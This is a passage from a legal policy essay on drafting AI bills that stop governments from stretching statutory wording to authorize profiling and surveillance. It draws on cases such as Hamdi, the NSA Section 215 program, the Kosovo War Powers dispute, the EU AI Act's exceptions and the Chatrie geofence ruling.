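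The clause needs its opening exception because a regulator that tests models needs power from the Act, and a flat denial would contradict the section that grants it. The second sentence is there to rebut the argument from implied permission. If S. 4656 contained that sentence, a Defense Department lawyer could not cite the bill's approval process as proof that Congress accepted profiling.

But the clause forbids nothing, so a police chief can accept it and still argue that the force's power comes from the city charter. Prosecutors got around the 1994 "solely" clause in the same way.

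An exclusivity clause deals with the police chief's reply:

> A public body may use an AI model to identify or profile a person only under the procedure in this Part, whatever other powers the body has.

This wording turns the procedure into a legal basis, because a body that completes the procedure may go ahead. It therefore suits a use that the legislature is willing to approve, not one that it wants to ban. It also covers only the practice it names, so an agency will look for an activity just outside the definition.

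Neither clause deals well with a vague law that the legislature passes five years later. A clear-statement rule is meant for that:

> No other law, whenever passed, permits a public body to use an AI model to identify or profile a person unless that law names the use and refers to this section.

The effect of each clause depends on where the public body gets its power. The table assumes a state law for the police force and a federal law for the other two bodies.

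| Clause | Police force with general powers | Ordinary federal agency | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-authorization | Can carry on under its general powers | Cannot cite the Act and needs another statute | Cannot cite the Act as approval, but may claim constitutional power |
| Exclusivity | Must follow the procedure | Must follow the procedure | Has only constitutional power left if he ignores the procedure |
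| Clear-statement | Has no power over the named use until a law names it | Cannot rely on vague laws | Cannot rely on a vague war or emergency law, unless a court finds its meaning clear anyway |

Drafters should also watch for clauses that look like non-authorization clauses but protect the agency from limits. The 1968 wiretap law provided that nothing in it would limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign threats. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that this provision granted the president no power and meant only that Congress had not tried to limit the powers he already had. Congress replaced the provision in 1978. An agency that wants an AI bill to say "nothing in this Act limits lawful intelligence activities" is seeking the same protection for its existing powers.

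### A disclaimer in a recital

The EU's AI Act puts a good non-authorization statement in a weak position, a recital. Under the European Commission's *Recital 63*, classifying an AI system as high-risk "should not be interpreted as indicating" that its use is lawful under other EU law or under national law. The recital gives polygraphs and emotion detection as examples. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 63*, a law firm's copy of the passage, adds that the Act does not generally provide the legal ground for processing personal data. Similarly, under the European Commission's *Recital 137*, meeting the Act's transparency duties does not by itself make a system lawful to use.

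This is the right answer to a police force that says, "The Act regulates our polygraph software, so the Act must allow it." But a recital is only a numbered explanation that comes before a law's articles. Courts use it to interpret an ambiguous article, and it cannot override a clear one. The police could therefore argue that the articles on high-risk systems are clear enough without the recital. American drafters face the same problem with the findings at the start of a bill.

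The AI Act partly makes up for this in its binding text. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers police tools only so far as EU or national law permits their use. This short qualification is right beside the words that a lawyer might otherwise cite as permission. A drafter should put the general clause in a numbered section and also repeat the qualification wherever the text mentions a government use.

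### The Non-Detention Act and Hamdi

The Non-Detention Act of 1971 contains a clause that any statute can satisfy. It bars the United States from imprisoning or detaining a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". Congress added this rule while repealing a Cold War law that let the attorney general detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency, because members feared a repeat of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

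The first draft would have allowed imprisonment only under Title 18, the federal criminal code. The Justice Department objected that some provisions on holding convicted people were in other titles, so Congress changed the wording to "Act of Congress". The objection was reasonable, but the change let the government look for authority in any statute on any subject.

Thirty years later, the military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, without charge. The government said he had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. It cited the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress had passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as its authority for holding him. That resolution let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible but did not mention detention.

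In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, O'Connor (2004), writing for four of the nine justices, called it "of no moment" that Congress had authorized force without mentioning detention. She reasoned that armies hold captured fighters to keep them from returning to battle, so in permitting force Congress had "clearly and unmistakably" authorized detention in the narrow circumstances of the case. A fifth justice agreed that Congress had authorized Hamdi's detention. The Court still let Hamdi contest the claim that he was an enemy fighter.

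Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, read the 1971 rule as a clear-statement rule. He pointed out that the wartime statute behind the internment did not mention detention either, and reasoned that a Congress determined to prevent another internment could hardly have meant to accept another vague statute. The government also cited a law that let the military pay for the care of prisoners. Souter answered that this law authorized spending money "if there are prisoners" but did not authorize taking any.

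Souter better explains why Congress passed the rule, but O'Connor's reading fits its words more easily, because the force resolution was an Act of Congress and taking prisoners is an ordinary part of fighting. The rule did not prevent the detention because it required a statute without specifying what the statute had to contain. A frontier AI bill that forbids profiling "except as authorized by law" would be weaker still, since a lawyer could argue that "law" includes regulations and, for an English police force, the common law.

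### The exclusivity clause in the surveillance act

Two years after *Hamdi*, the Justice Department used the ruling to justify surveillance despite a clause that looked much stricter. FISA, enacted in 1978, required orders from a special court and made its own procedures, and those of the criminal wiretap law, "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. But soon after September 11, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept calls and messages into and out of the United States without such orders if the agency linked one of the parties to al Qaeda.

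The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) defended the program after it became public. Its argument about FISA ran in four steps:

1. A separate section of FISA punished officials who conducted electronic surveillance "except as authorized by statute". It did not say "by this statute".
2. The 2001 force resolution is a statute.
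3. Under *Hamdi*, the resolution covers the basic methods of war without naming them, and armies have always intercepted enemy communications.
4. The exclusivity clause listed the surveillance laws that existed in 1978. Congress could not have meant it to stop later Congresses from adding others.

FISA also allowed surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war, to give Congress time to consider amendments. Opponents of the program could fairly say that Congress had already decided what should happen in a war. The department replied that Congress had last declared war in the 1940s, and that a resolution authorizing force normally has more detail than a declaration. It also said that expecting Congress to amend FISA specifically in the days after an attack was "unreasonable and wholly impractical", and that a specific amendment would have revealed the method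 to the enemy.

The argument about speed has some merit. But Congress amended FISA that October, in the USA PATRIOT Act, and could have added this power then. The department described those amendments as corrections to FISA's general operation. The argument about secrecy is too broad, because it would excuse the government from asking for any secret power by name.

The exclusivity clause failed because lawyers used a looser exception in the penalty section to reinterpret the clause's strict wording. Congress amended both provisions in 2008. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, only "an express statutory authorization for electronic surveillance", or for intercepting domestic communications, can now add to the exclusive means. In the penalty section, Congress replaced the words "authorized by statute" with a list of the surveillance laws by chapter and any other authorizations that meet the new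 test.

A resolution that never mentions surveillance should fail that test. The word "express" does not guarantee that result, since O'Connor had called the force resolution "explicit congressional authorization" for detention. The words "for electronic surveillance" help more, because they specify the subject the later law must address. But Congress did not require a later law to mention the exclusivity clause, so some room for argument remains.

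The department also had a fallback argument that no drafting could have prevented. It argued that if FISA did forbid the program, FISA would be unconstitutional as applied to it, because the president has his own power to monitor an enemy in wartime. The committee that settled FISA's final text had already acknowledged that making the procedures exclusive "does not foreclose a different decision by the Supreme Court".

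### The War Powers Resolution and Kosovo

Congress wrote an even stricter rule in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to end hostilities within 60 days of reporting them unless Congress authorizes them to continue. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had found approval for the Vietnam War in defense spending bills and an extension of the draft. To counter that ruling, section 8 of the resolution provides that authority to use troops "shall not be inferred" from any law, including a spending law, unless the law specifically authorizes the use of troops and states that it is "intended to constitute specific statutory authorization" under the resolution.

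On 24 March 1999 the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. On 28 April the House of Representatives voted against declaring war and against ordering a withdrawal. A resolution authorizing the air strikes failed on a 213 to 213 tie. In May, Congress passed an emergency spending act with more than $5 billion for the Kosovo effort. The act did not mention the War Powers Resolution, and the bombing continued after that resolution's 60-day limit ran out a few days later.

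The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) explains why the Justice Department thought the fighting could lawfully continue. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned that one Congress cannot bind a later one. A later Congress may therefore authorize a war in any form, including a spending law, without using "magical passwords" that an earlier Congress chose. The office treated section 8 of the War Powers Resolution as only a "background principle". If a spending law is entirely ambiguous, its silence about the Resolution may show that Congress did not mean to approve the fighting. If Congress's intent is clear, the later law prevails.

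The office found Congress's intent clear. Congress had funded a particular operation, and its members knew what the money was for. It had limited its 1993 funding for Somalia to protecting troops or bringing them home, but it put no such limit on this money.

The general principle is sound, but the spending act is a poor example of clear intent. As Lawfare puts it, Congress declined to formally authorize the use of force but funded it. A member who votes to supply pilots already flying missions does not necessarily approve of the war, as a federal appeals court observed in 1973. Congress also knew how to meet section 8, since it had used the required words for Lebanon in 1983 and for the Gulf War in 1991. It left them out in 1999, weeks after a tied vote, which suggests that it had not agreed to authorize anything.

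Thirty-one members of Congress sued, but the judges dismissed the case because the members had no standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The executive branch's reading therefore remained in place without a court ruling on whether it was correct.

The department's 2006 paper on surveillance quotes section 8 as an example of the "far clearer statutory language" that FISA lacked. The Office of Legal Counsel prepared that paper six years after it refused to treat section 8 as binding. Drafters should therefore not expect any wording to settle the dispute.

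### When judges ask for clear authority themselves

Courts sometimes refuse to read a vague grant of power broadly, even when no clause tells them to. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners.

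In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" "cannot bear such weight". The law lists nine verbs, and none of them refers to tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words like "duty" and often sets caps and time limits. In the law's almost fifty years, no previous president had read it to authorize tariffs.

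Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett added a broader reason. A president who claims an extraordinary power must "point to clear congressional authorization". This judge-made clear-statement rule is called the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough and did not rely on the doctrine.

The ruling will help anyone who challenges a stretched reading of a federal emergency law, but it is a weak substitute for a clause in an AI bill. The government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, but it has never made the same concession about intelligence gathering. The doctrine also depends on how large and unusual the claimed power is, and quietly using a model to profile a few hundred people may not seem large enough. The ruling also doesn't address the powers of a city police force.

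The ruling also left open whether the president could impose the tariffs under other statutes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that he could impose most of them that way, and the majority declined to speculate. The tariffs had stayed in force during the case because the two lower courts that ruled against them paused their rulings until the Supreme Court decided, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

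### Wording that makes an override visible

The Kosovo opinion rests on an old principle. In 1810 the Supreme Court wrote that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", and the English jurist William Blackstone had written much the same about Parliament in 1765. A legislature can repeal a clause, or pass a law that plainly contradicts it, unless a constitution prevents this.

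A clause can still control how courts read a later law that does not address the subject. A federal law that settled Native American land claims in Maine provided that later federal laws for the benefit of Native Americans would not apply there unless Congress specifically extended them to the state. Congress then passed a national law on tribal gambling that did not mention Maine, and in 1996 a federal appeals court held that the gambling law did not apply there. The judges called the earlier provision an interpretive aid, binding on later Congresses "only to the extent that they choose to be bound". The provision was effective because the gambling law did not address Maine at all, whereas the Kosovo spending act paid for the very operation in dispute.

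A realistic aim is therefore to make legislators override the clause openly if they override it at all. The clear-statement rule needs more detail to do that:

> A later law permits a use listed in this section only if it names that use and states that it is an exception to this section. A law about funding, emergencies, military force or the general powers of a public body is not such a law. If the meaning of a later law is in doubt, it does not permit the use. No regulation, policy or contract may permit it.

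Each part of the clause addresses one of the failures. If a later law must name the use, a general grant such as "all necessary and appropriate force" does not satisfy the clause, although a court may still follow O'Connor. Requiring the later law to cite the section also has a practical benefit, because a legislator's staff or a journalist can search a thousand-page bill for the section number. A search of the USA PATRIOT Act for cell-site simulators would not have led anyone to the phrase "signaling information". Congress has used such a reference rule in its limits on military aid with clearing landmines, which a later law overrides only if it "specifically refers to this section" and identifies the provision it displaces.

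The excluded laws are ones in which government lawyers have looked for authority before. The list will not defeat a later law whose meaning is plain, but it gives the later legislature notice. The sentence about doubt has the best chance of surviving, because even the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that an ambiguous spending law might not count as authorization.

The last sentence is the strongest of the four. A legislature can bind officials who get their powers from it, though not its own successors. Under a clause like this, a British police force could not give itself the power by publishing a policy, and a Pentagon contract for "any lawful use" would not cover a use that the section forbids. A president could still claim an independent power under the Constitution.

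A legislature acting in a hurry may forget the required words, which could leave an agency without a power that members meant to give it. That risk is real after an attack, when a few days may matter. But it is easy to manage, because the executive branch will know about the clause and can put the required words in the bill it sends to Congress. In 1991 Congress met section 8's requirement for the Gulf War with a single sentence.

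## Drafting definitions and exceptions that are hard to stretch

The strength of a clause that forbids a use of AI until a statute names it depends on the words describing that use. In the best-documented American example of a stretched reading, government lawyers interpreted the ordinary word "relevant" to cover the phone records of most of the country.

### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

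Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, to order a business to hand over "any tangible things". The FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation". A "threat assessment", an early inquiry that agents may open without specific facts, did not qualify as an authorized investigation.

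In May 2006 the court first approved orders requiring phone companies to send their customers' calling records to the National Security Agency (NSA) every day. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not names or what people said. The NSA kept them for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts, those numbers' contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 40 different contacts, a single search could reach more than 65,000 numbers.

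Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. The U.S. government defended it that August in a white paper, *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). Courts already treated relevance as a loose standard for subpoenas and had let investigators demand large sets of records to find a few useful ones. In one fraud case, a doctor had to produce 15,000 patient files. The government argued that calling records connect to one another, so analysts need the whole set to find a hidden link between two suspects. By this argument, the whole set was relevant even though almost every record concerned innocent people. The government also pointed out that Congress had rejected wording that would have limited Section 215 to suspected terrorists. But it conceded that the earlier cases did not involve collection on this scale.

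Three of the five members of a federal oversight agency rejected the argument in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). They gave four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Calling the whole country's records "relevant" left the word with no limit.
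- The section covered records that a company already held, and did not let the government order new ones every day.
- Only the FBI could obtain records under the section, and the NSA was collecting them.

The majority also found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Both considered the government's reading reasonable and noted that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. Brand thought the courts should settle the question, and feared that condemning years of good-faith work would make agencies timid. She also thought the majority had undervalued the program, because records that nobody needs today could be critical when analysts are urgently trying to stop an attack. Cook stressed that officials had looked at less than 0.0001% of individuals'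 information. But both wanted the NSA to trace chains of calls for fewer steps and keep the records for less time.

The judges' approval deserves less weight, despite the number, because the secret court had heard only from the government. A federal appeals court in New York heard both sides and ruled against the program in May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It held that a record must be relevant to a particular investigation, not to counterterrorism in general. The court wrote that the government's reading "defies any limiting principle" and would cover financial and medical records too. That reading also made the exclusion of threat assessments pointless, because the NSA was collecting data before anyone had a reason to start an inquiry. The court expected a decision of this size to follow substantial debate and be expressed in "unmistakable language".

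The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The court refused to infer approval of a secret interpretation. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee had not shared the briefing paper with other House members.

The oversight board observed, and the court agreed, that if data becomes relevant because a search method needs it, a method that can search everything makes everything relevant. This matters more now because a frontier model can read a whole archive. A bill that lets an agency use such a model to analyze "relevant" data therefore sets almost no limit on what the agency can analyze.

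### The specific selection term

Less than a month after the ruling, the U.S. Congress passed the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*. The act kept the relevance standard but barred any order under section 215 without a "specific selection term". The term must identify a particular person, account, address or device, or be "any other specific identifier", and it must narrow the request as far as reasonably practicable.

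The definition also excludes obvious workarounds. A phone company's name does not count unless the company is itself under investigation, and a city, state, zip code or area code does not count on its own. Congress also added a selection-term requirement to the intelligence version of the pen register law, which made it harder for lawyers to revive bulk collection under a related power. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the new law, *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions*, the government must also release redacted court opinions that interpret the term in a novel or significant way, which makes another secret redefinition less likely.

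The change ended the nationwide program after a 180-day transition that Congress allowed. During that transition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2015 that the court had renewed the old collection. In Senate testimony, the national security lawyer Jamil Jaffer called the amended section "fairly uncontroversial".

The USA FREEDOM Act's ban on bulk collection still allowed very large collections. The blog emptywheel (2015) warned that intelligence agencies use "bulk" to mean "everything", so a promise to end bulk collection ruled out only taking it all. For daily collection of calling records, Congress adopted a tighter definition of the permitted search terms, limiting them to an individual, account or personal device, but analysts could still follow two steps of contacts from each target. In 2017, 40 targets produced more than 500 million records, including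 duplicates, according to the intelligence agencies.

The catch-all phrase caused a different problem. The Hill's *Government used Patriot Act to gather website visitor logs in 2019* reports that the director of national intelligence first told Senator Ron Wyden the government had not used section 215 to get internet search terms. He later added that one order had produced logs of which computers in a foreign country had visited a single American web page. A web page is a specific identifier in the ordinary sense, but a popular one can have millions of visitors. Wyden had asked in a letter whether everyone who visited a site would count as a target.

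The selection term worked much better than "relevant" because a judge can check whether an application contains one. A drafter could improve on it by deleting "any other specific identifier" and capping the number of people whose records one order may reach.

### Defining by device, function or effect

A drafter also has to decide how to describe the AI use that a rule covers.

| Definition | Example | Gain | Risk |
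|---|---|---|---|
| By device | "A device attached to a telephone line" | Everyone can tell what the rule covers | The next device falls outside it |
| By function | "A process that records signaling information" | The rule covers new equipment that does the same job | The words reach tools that nobody discussed |
| By effect on people | "Identifying a person or inferring their religion" | The rule applies whatever technique the agency uses | The agency can deny that the effect occurred |

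The pen register statute moved from the first kind of definition to the second in 2001 and had trouble with both, because the same definition set the scope of the ban and of its exception. Stretching a ban protects more people, but stretching an exception gives an agency more power. A frontier AI bill should therefore define the forbidden conduct broadly, by its effect, and each permitted use narrowly, by a specific system and function.

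Cook's dissent shows how an agency might deny an effect. She distinguished collecting information from actually looking at it, and Brand similarly thought that data nobody views causes no actual privacy violation, only a risk of one. With a frontier model, an agency could extend that argument to the analysis itself. The model might sort a million people by likely religion and show an official only ten names. A definition can settle the point:

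> "Profiling" means using software to identify a person, or to infer or predict a person's movements, associations, beliefs, health or conduct. It takes place when the software processes the data, whether or not anyone reads the result.

This wording would also cover a detective's spreadsheet of a suspect's phone calls. The bill should include a specific exception for searches about a named suspect, because softening the definition would weaken the rule for everyone.

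### Why training compute is the wrong limit for state use

Many frontier AI rules define the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

A training-compute threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers have duties. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, the figure roughly tracks capability, and the threshold spares small firms. But the harm that a police force or agency can do with a model depends much more on what data the agency has and how it uses the results. PredPol's forecasts and Chicago's list needed a tiny fraction of the compute that such a threshold covers.

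Suppose a law forbids police to profile people with a "frontier model", using the developer's definition. A department could still lawfully profile people with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. It could also use a small model that a contractor trained on a larger model's answers, which can give the small model much of the larger one's skill. Training methods also improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

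Limits on state use should therefore have their own definition, in their own part of the bill:

> This Part applies to a public body's use of any AI model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it or who trained or adapted it.

Drafters should also check for indirect links. If the part on state use uses the term "covered model" and another section defines that term by compute, the part on state use still depends on the compute threshold.

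### The exceptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and then lists exceptions. The most detailed concern live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification by police in public places. Article 5(1)(h) allows it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
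2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, if national law punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

The Act does not itself give police this power. A member state must first pass a national law with detailed rules, and it may allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If they do not get approval, they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify national regulators of each use, and those regulators report to the European Commission every year.

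These rules are much tighter than the British ones, and police cannot use an exception unless national law allows it. But governments could stretch some of the terms. An attack can be "foreseeable" for years. The list of crimes includes sabotage and environmental crime, which national laws define differently, so a government that prosecuted climate protesters for sabotage might claim the third exception. The ban also covers only "real-time" use. The Act counts short delays as real time to prevent evasion, but it does not set a limit in minutes.

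The ban on crime prediction is looser. Article 5(1)(d) forbids assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. As with the 1994 American law on phone tracking, a lawyer can try to get around "solely" by adding another input. A police force could add one old arrest to a risk score and argue that the score no longer rests on profiling alone. The better answer is that scoring someone by past arrests is still profiling, but the text leaves room for dispute. Forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, fall outside the ban because it covers predictions about people.

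The widest exception is in Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body uses them. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so removing the exception entirely was never realistic. The word "exclusively" narrows it, because a system that police also use for ordinary crime falls under the Act. But the agency describes its own purpose, often in secret, and the Act does not require anyone outside the agency to check that description.

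### How member states have used them

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The German state of Hesse amended its police law to allow live facial recognition, and police began using it around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a change aimed at Budapest's Pride march. Attending a banned march was a minor offense, not one of the crimes the Act lists. But if police analyze the images afterwards, they can argue that the ban on live use does not apply.

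Italy's government and opposition were arguing over facial recognition in July 2026, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026), and the country had switched on a live system by 1 October. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) describes this as part of a flurry of activity across Europe and notes that the EU's fundamental rights agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

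Meanwhile, the EU has delayed the rules meant to govern police AI that the Act does not ban. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July (Cooley, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these include systems used in law enforcement.

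The delay makes any narrow reading of a ban more useful to police. A risk score that falls outside the ban because it does not rest "solely" on profiling would normally be classed as high-risk and subject to testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but those duties do not apply until December 2027. Neither does the Act's requirement that police get approval for retrospective facial searches, although national law and data protection law still cover those searches.

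Police have a strong case for the exceptions for live facial recognition. If someone is walking an abducted child through a railway station, searching the footage the next morning is too late, and no officer can remember several hundred faces. Police in London have used live cameras to find people wanted for rape and kidnap. The EU's conditions are also stricter than most countries', since a judge or independent authority has to approve the use.

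European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, campaigned for a complete ban instead. Opponents of the exceptions argue that a camera has to scan everyone to find one person, however narrow the purpose. Once a city has installed the system, a government only has to change the law, or interpret it broadly, to search for someone else. Hungary's law supports that fear, because its parliament extended facial recognition to protesters while the Act was already in force. The police argument justifies an exception for finding an abducted child, but not wording loose enough to allow other uses.

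### Writing a closed exception

An exception is closed if a lawyer cannot add to it by interpretation. It needs a named body, a named purpose, a named approver, a time limit and a rule against analogy. An exception to a ban on joining records about people might read:

> The State Police may use an AI model to join records about a person only to find a named child whom a parent or guardian has reported abducted. A judge of the Superior Court must first approve the search in writing and name the databases. Approval ends after seven days. This exception does not extend to any other body, purpose or system on the ground that it is similar, urgent or less intrusive.

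Naming the agency that holds a power prevents other agencies from claiming it, as British immigration officials did when they relied on a ruling about police constables. The drafter should also forbid the State Police to run searches for others, because officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' limits by asking neighboring agencies to run searches for them.

The purpose should describe a fact that an outsider can check, such as a report that a named child has been abducted. "A foreseeable threat" depends on an official's opinion. Words like "including", "such as", "other similar" and "relevant" make a closed list open-ended.

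The approver must be from outside the body that wants the search. The seven-day limit covers one search, so that a search for one child cannot turn into a permanent database. A judge could approve a second week only after a new application.

The last sentence of the clause addresses the argument that the legislature must have meant to allow a milder version of what it permitted. Without it, an agency might claim that if it may join records to find a child, it may surely join fewer records to find a car thief.

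Emergencies need their own closed rule. The USA FREEDOM Act let the attorney general demand records before a judge had approved the order, if an application followed within seven days. If the judge refused, the government could not use the records in any proceeding, and could use information about Americans in other ways only with their consent or to deal with a threat of death or serious injury. The AI Act's 24-hour deadline is better for a search that may be over in minutes, and the Act also requires deletion. An American bill could combine the European deadline and deletion rule with the USA FREEDOM Act's limits on later use.

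A closed list of exceptions will sometimes omit cases it should cover. Legislators who thought of abducted children may have forgotten adults with dementia who wander from home, and police would have to wait for an amendment. The drafter can reduce that risk by asking police, before the bill passes, which cases they expect, and adding those that deserve an exception.

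## Remedies, notice and expiry dates

Police will sometimes go beyond even a narrowly drafted exception, and a court will have to decide whether they broke the law. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, found that courts have taken up to a decade to agree on how the Fourth Amendment applies to a new police tool, so police can expect to use one for years without a warrant. The next drafting step is to get disputes before a judge sooner and give the ruling practical consequences.

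### Seven years after a robbery

The case behind *Chatrie* began on 20 May 2019, when an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. On 14 June police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its location records for every phone near a place at a given time. Google first sent data without names on 19 users who had been within 150 meters, then the wider movements of nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie. The courts then took these steps:

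- **2022.** A federal trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors use the evidence because police had reasonably relied on it. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed.
- **2024.** A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, held that police had not conducted a search at all.
- **2025.** The full Fourth Circuit divided 7–7 on that question and upheld the result in one sentence.
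- **29 June 2026.** The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that it was a search.

Meanwhile police adopted the method widely. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. In July 2025 Google moved the records onto users' phones, and it told the justices that it could no longer answer such warrants. The ruling therefore came about a year after the method stopped working at Google, which had received most of the demands. The ruling still affects other companies. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) lists Instagram, Tinder and Candy Crush among the apps that can collect location data.

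The Court left the warrant's validity to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held its later stages invalid. Officers had first asked for extra data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The majority also left open whether prosecutors could keep the evidence. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that they almost certainly can. Justice Alito complained in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome. The majority replied that judges may settle the constitutional question first to guide police. By October the Fourth Circuit had scheduled a new argument, as *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

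Chatrie knew what to challenge because police had asked a magistrate for a warrant, described the method in their application and then prosecuted him. Most people under surveillance lack these advantages.

### Notice, and who can sue without it

Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who worked with people abroad challenged Section 702, the foreign intelligence law, on the day it took effect in 2008. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed their case for lack of standing by five votes to four, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Some had paid for travel to meet clients in person rather than risk a phone call, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

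The majority said this would not protect the law from review, because the government had to notify anyone against whom it planned to use evidence from the surveillance. But prosecutors were not giving notice when the surveillance had led them to other evidence. The Justice Department changed its practice later that year and notified Jamshid Muhtorov, whom it had charged in Colorado with supporting a terrorist group, so he could challenge the surveillance. An appeals court ruled against him in 2021, so giving notice also led to a public ruling in the government's favor.

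Congress has been inconsistent about what it offers people under surveillance:

| Law | Does the government have to tell the target? | Does the statute exclude unlawful evidence? | Fixed damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act (1968) | Yes, within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge postpones it | Yes for calls and conversations, no for email | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more |
| Pen/trap statute (1986) | No | No | None |
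| Stored Communications Act (1986), for customer records | No | No | At least $1,000 |
| FISA (1978) | Only if the government uses the evidence against them | Yes | $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more |

The pen/trap statute, which prosecutors applied to cell-site simulators, has the weakest protections in every column of the table. The statute's sealed orders and the FBI's secrecy agreements kept challenges to the device out of court for years.

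A rule on AI profiling could follow the Wiretap Act:

> A public body that uses an AI model to identify or profile a named person must tell that person within 90 days what it did and which provision allowed it. A judge may postpone notice for up to 90 days at a time if notice would endanger someone or an active investigation. Each year the body must publish how many people its searches covered, including people it did not name.

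The clause does not require individual notice to everyone whose data a model processes, because police might have to identify people to notify them. In *Chatrie*, 16 of the 19 users remained anonymous, and identifying them just to send a letter would have made the intrusion worse. The annual count includes people who are not individually notified.

Police can fairly object that notifying one suspect may warn others in an investigation that can last for years, as with a drug network, and that some will destroy evidence or threaten witnesses. But American police have worked with the wiretap notice rule since 1968, and it lets judges postpone notice. The greater danger is that judges will postpone it routinely, so a drafter should require new facts for each extension and a different judge to decide extensions after the first year.

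Some disputes will still have no defendant to bring them. The USA FREEDOM Act created a panel of outside lawyers who can argue before the secret surveillance court. The court must appoint one in a case that raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. These lawyers cannot appeal, which is a serious gap. Magistrate judges disagreed about live phone tracking for years, partly because usually only the government could take a case higher. A state could give its advocate a right of appeal, but in federal court an advocate with no personal stake might lack standing.

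### How a bad statute can save the evidence

Prosecutors may still be able to use evidence from a search that a defendant has proved unconstitutional. Courts normally exclude such evidence, mainly to deter police from making more unlawful searches. But in *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court made a good-faith exception for officers who reasonably relied on a judge's warrant, reasoning that exclusion does little to deter them. *Davis v. United States* (2011) applied the exception to officers who had followed a binding court precedent that the Supreme Court later rejected.

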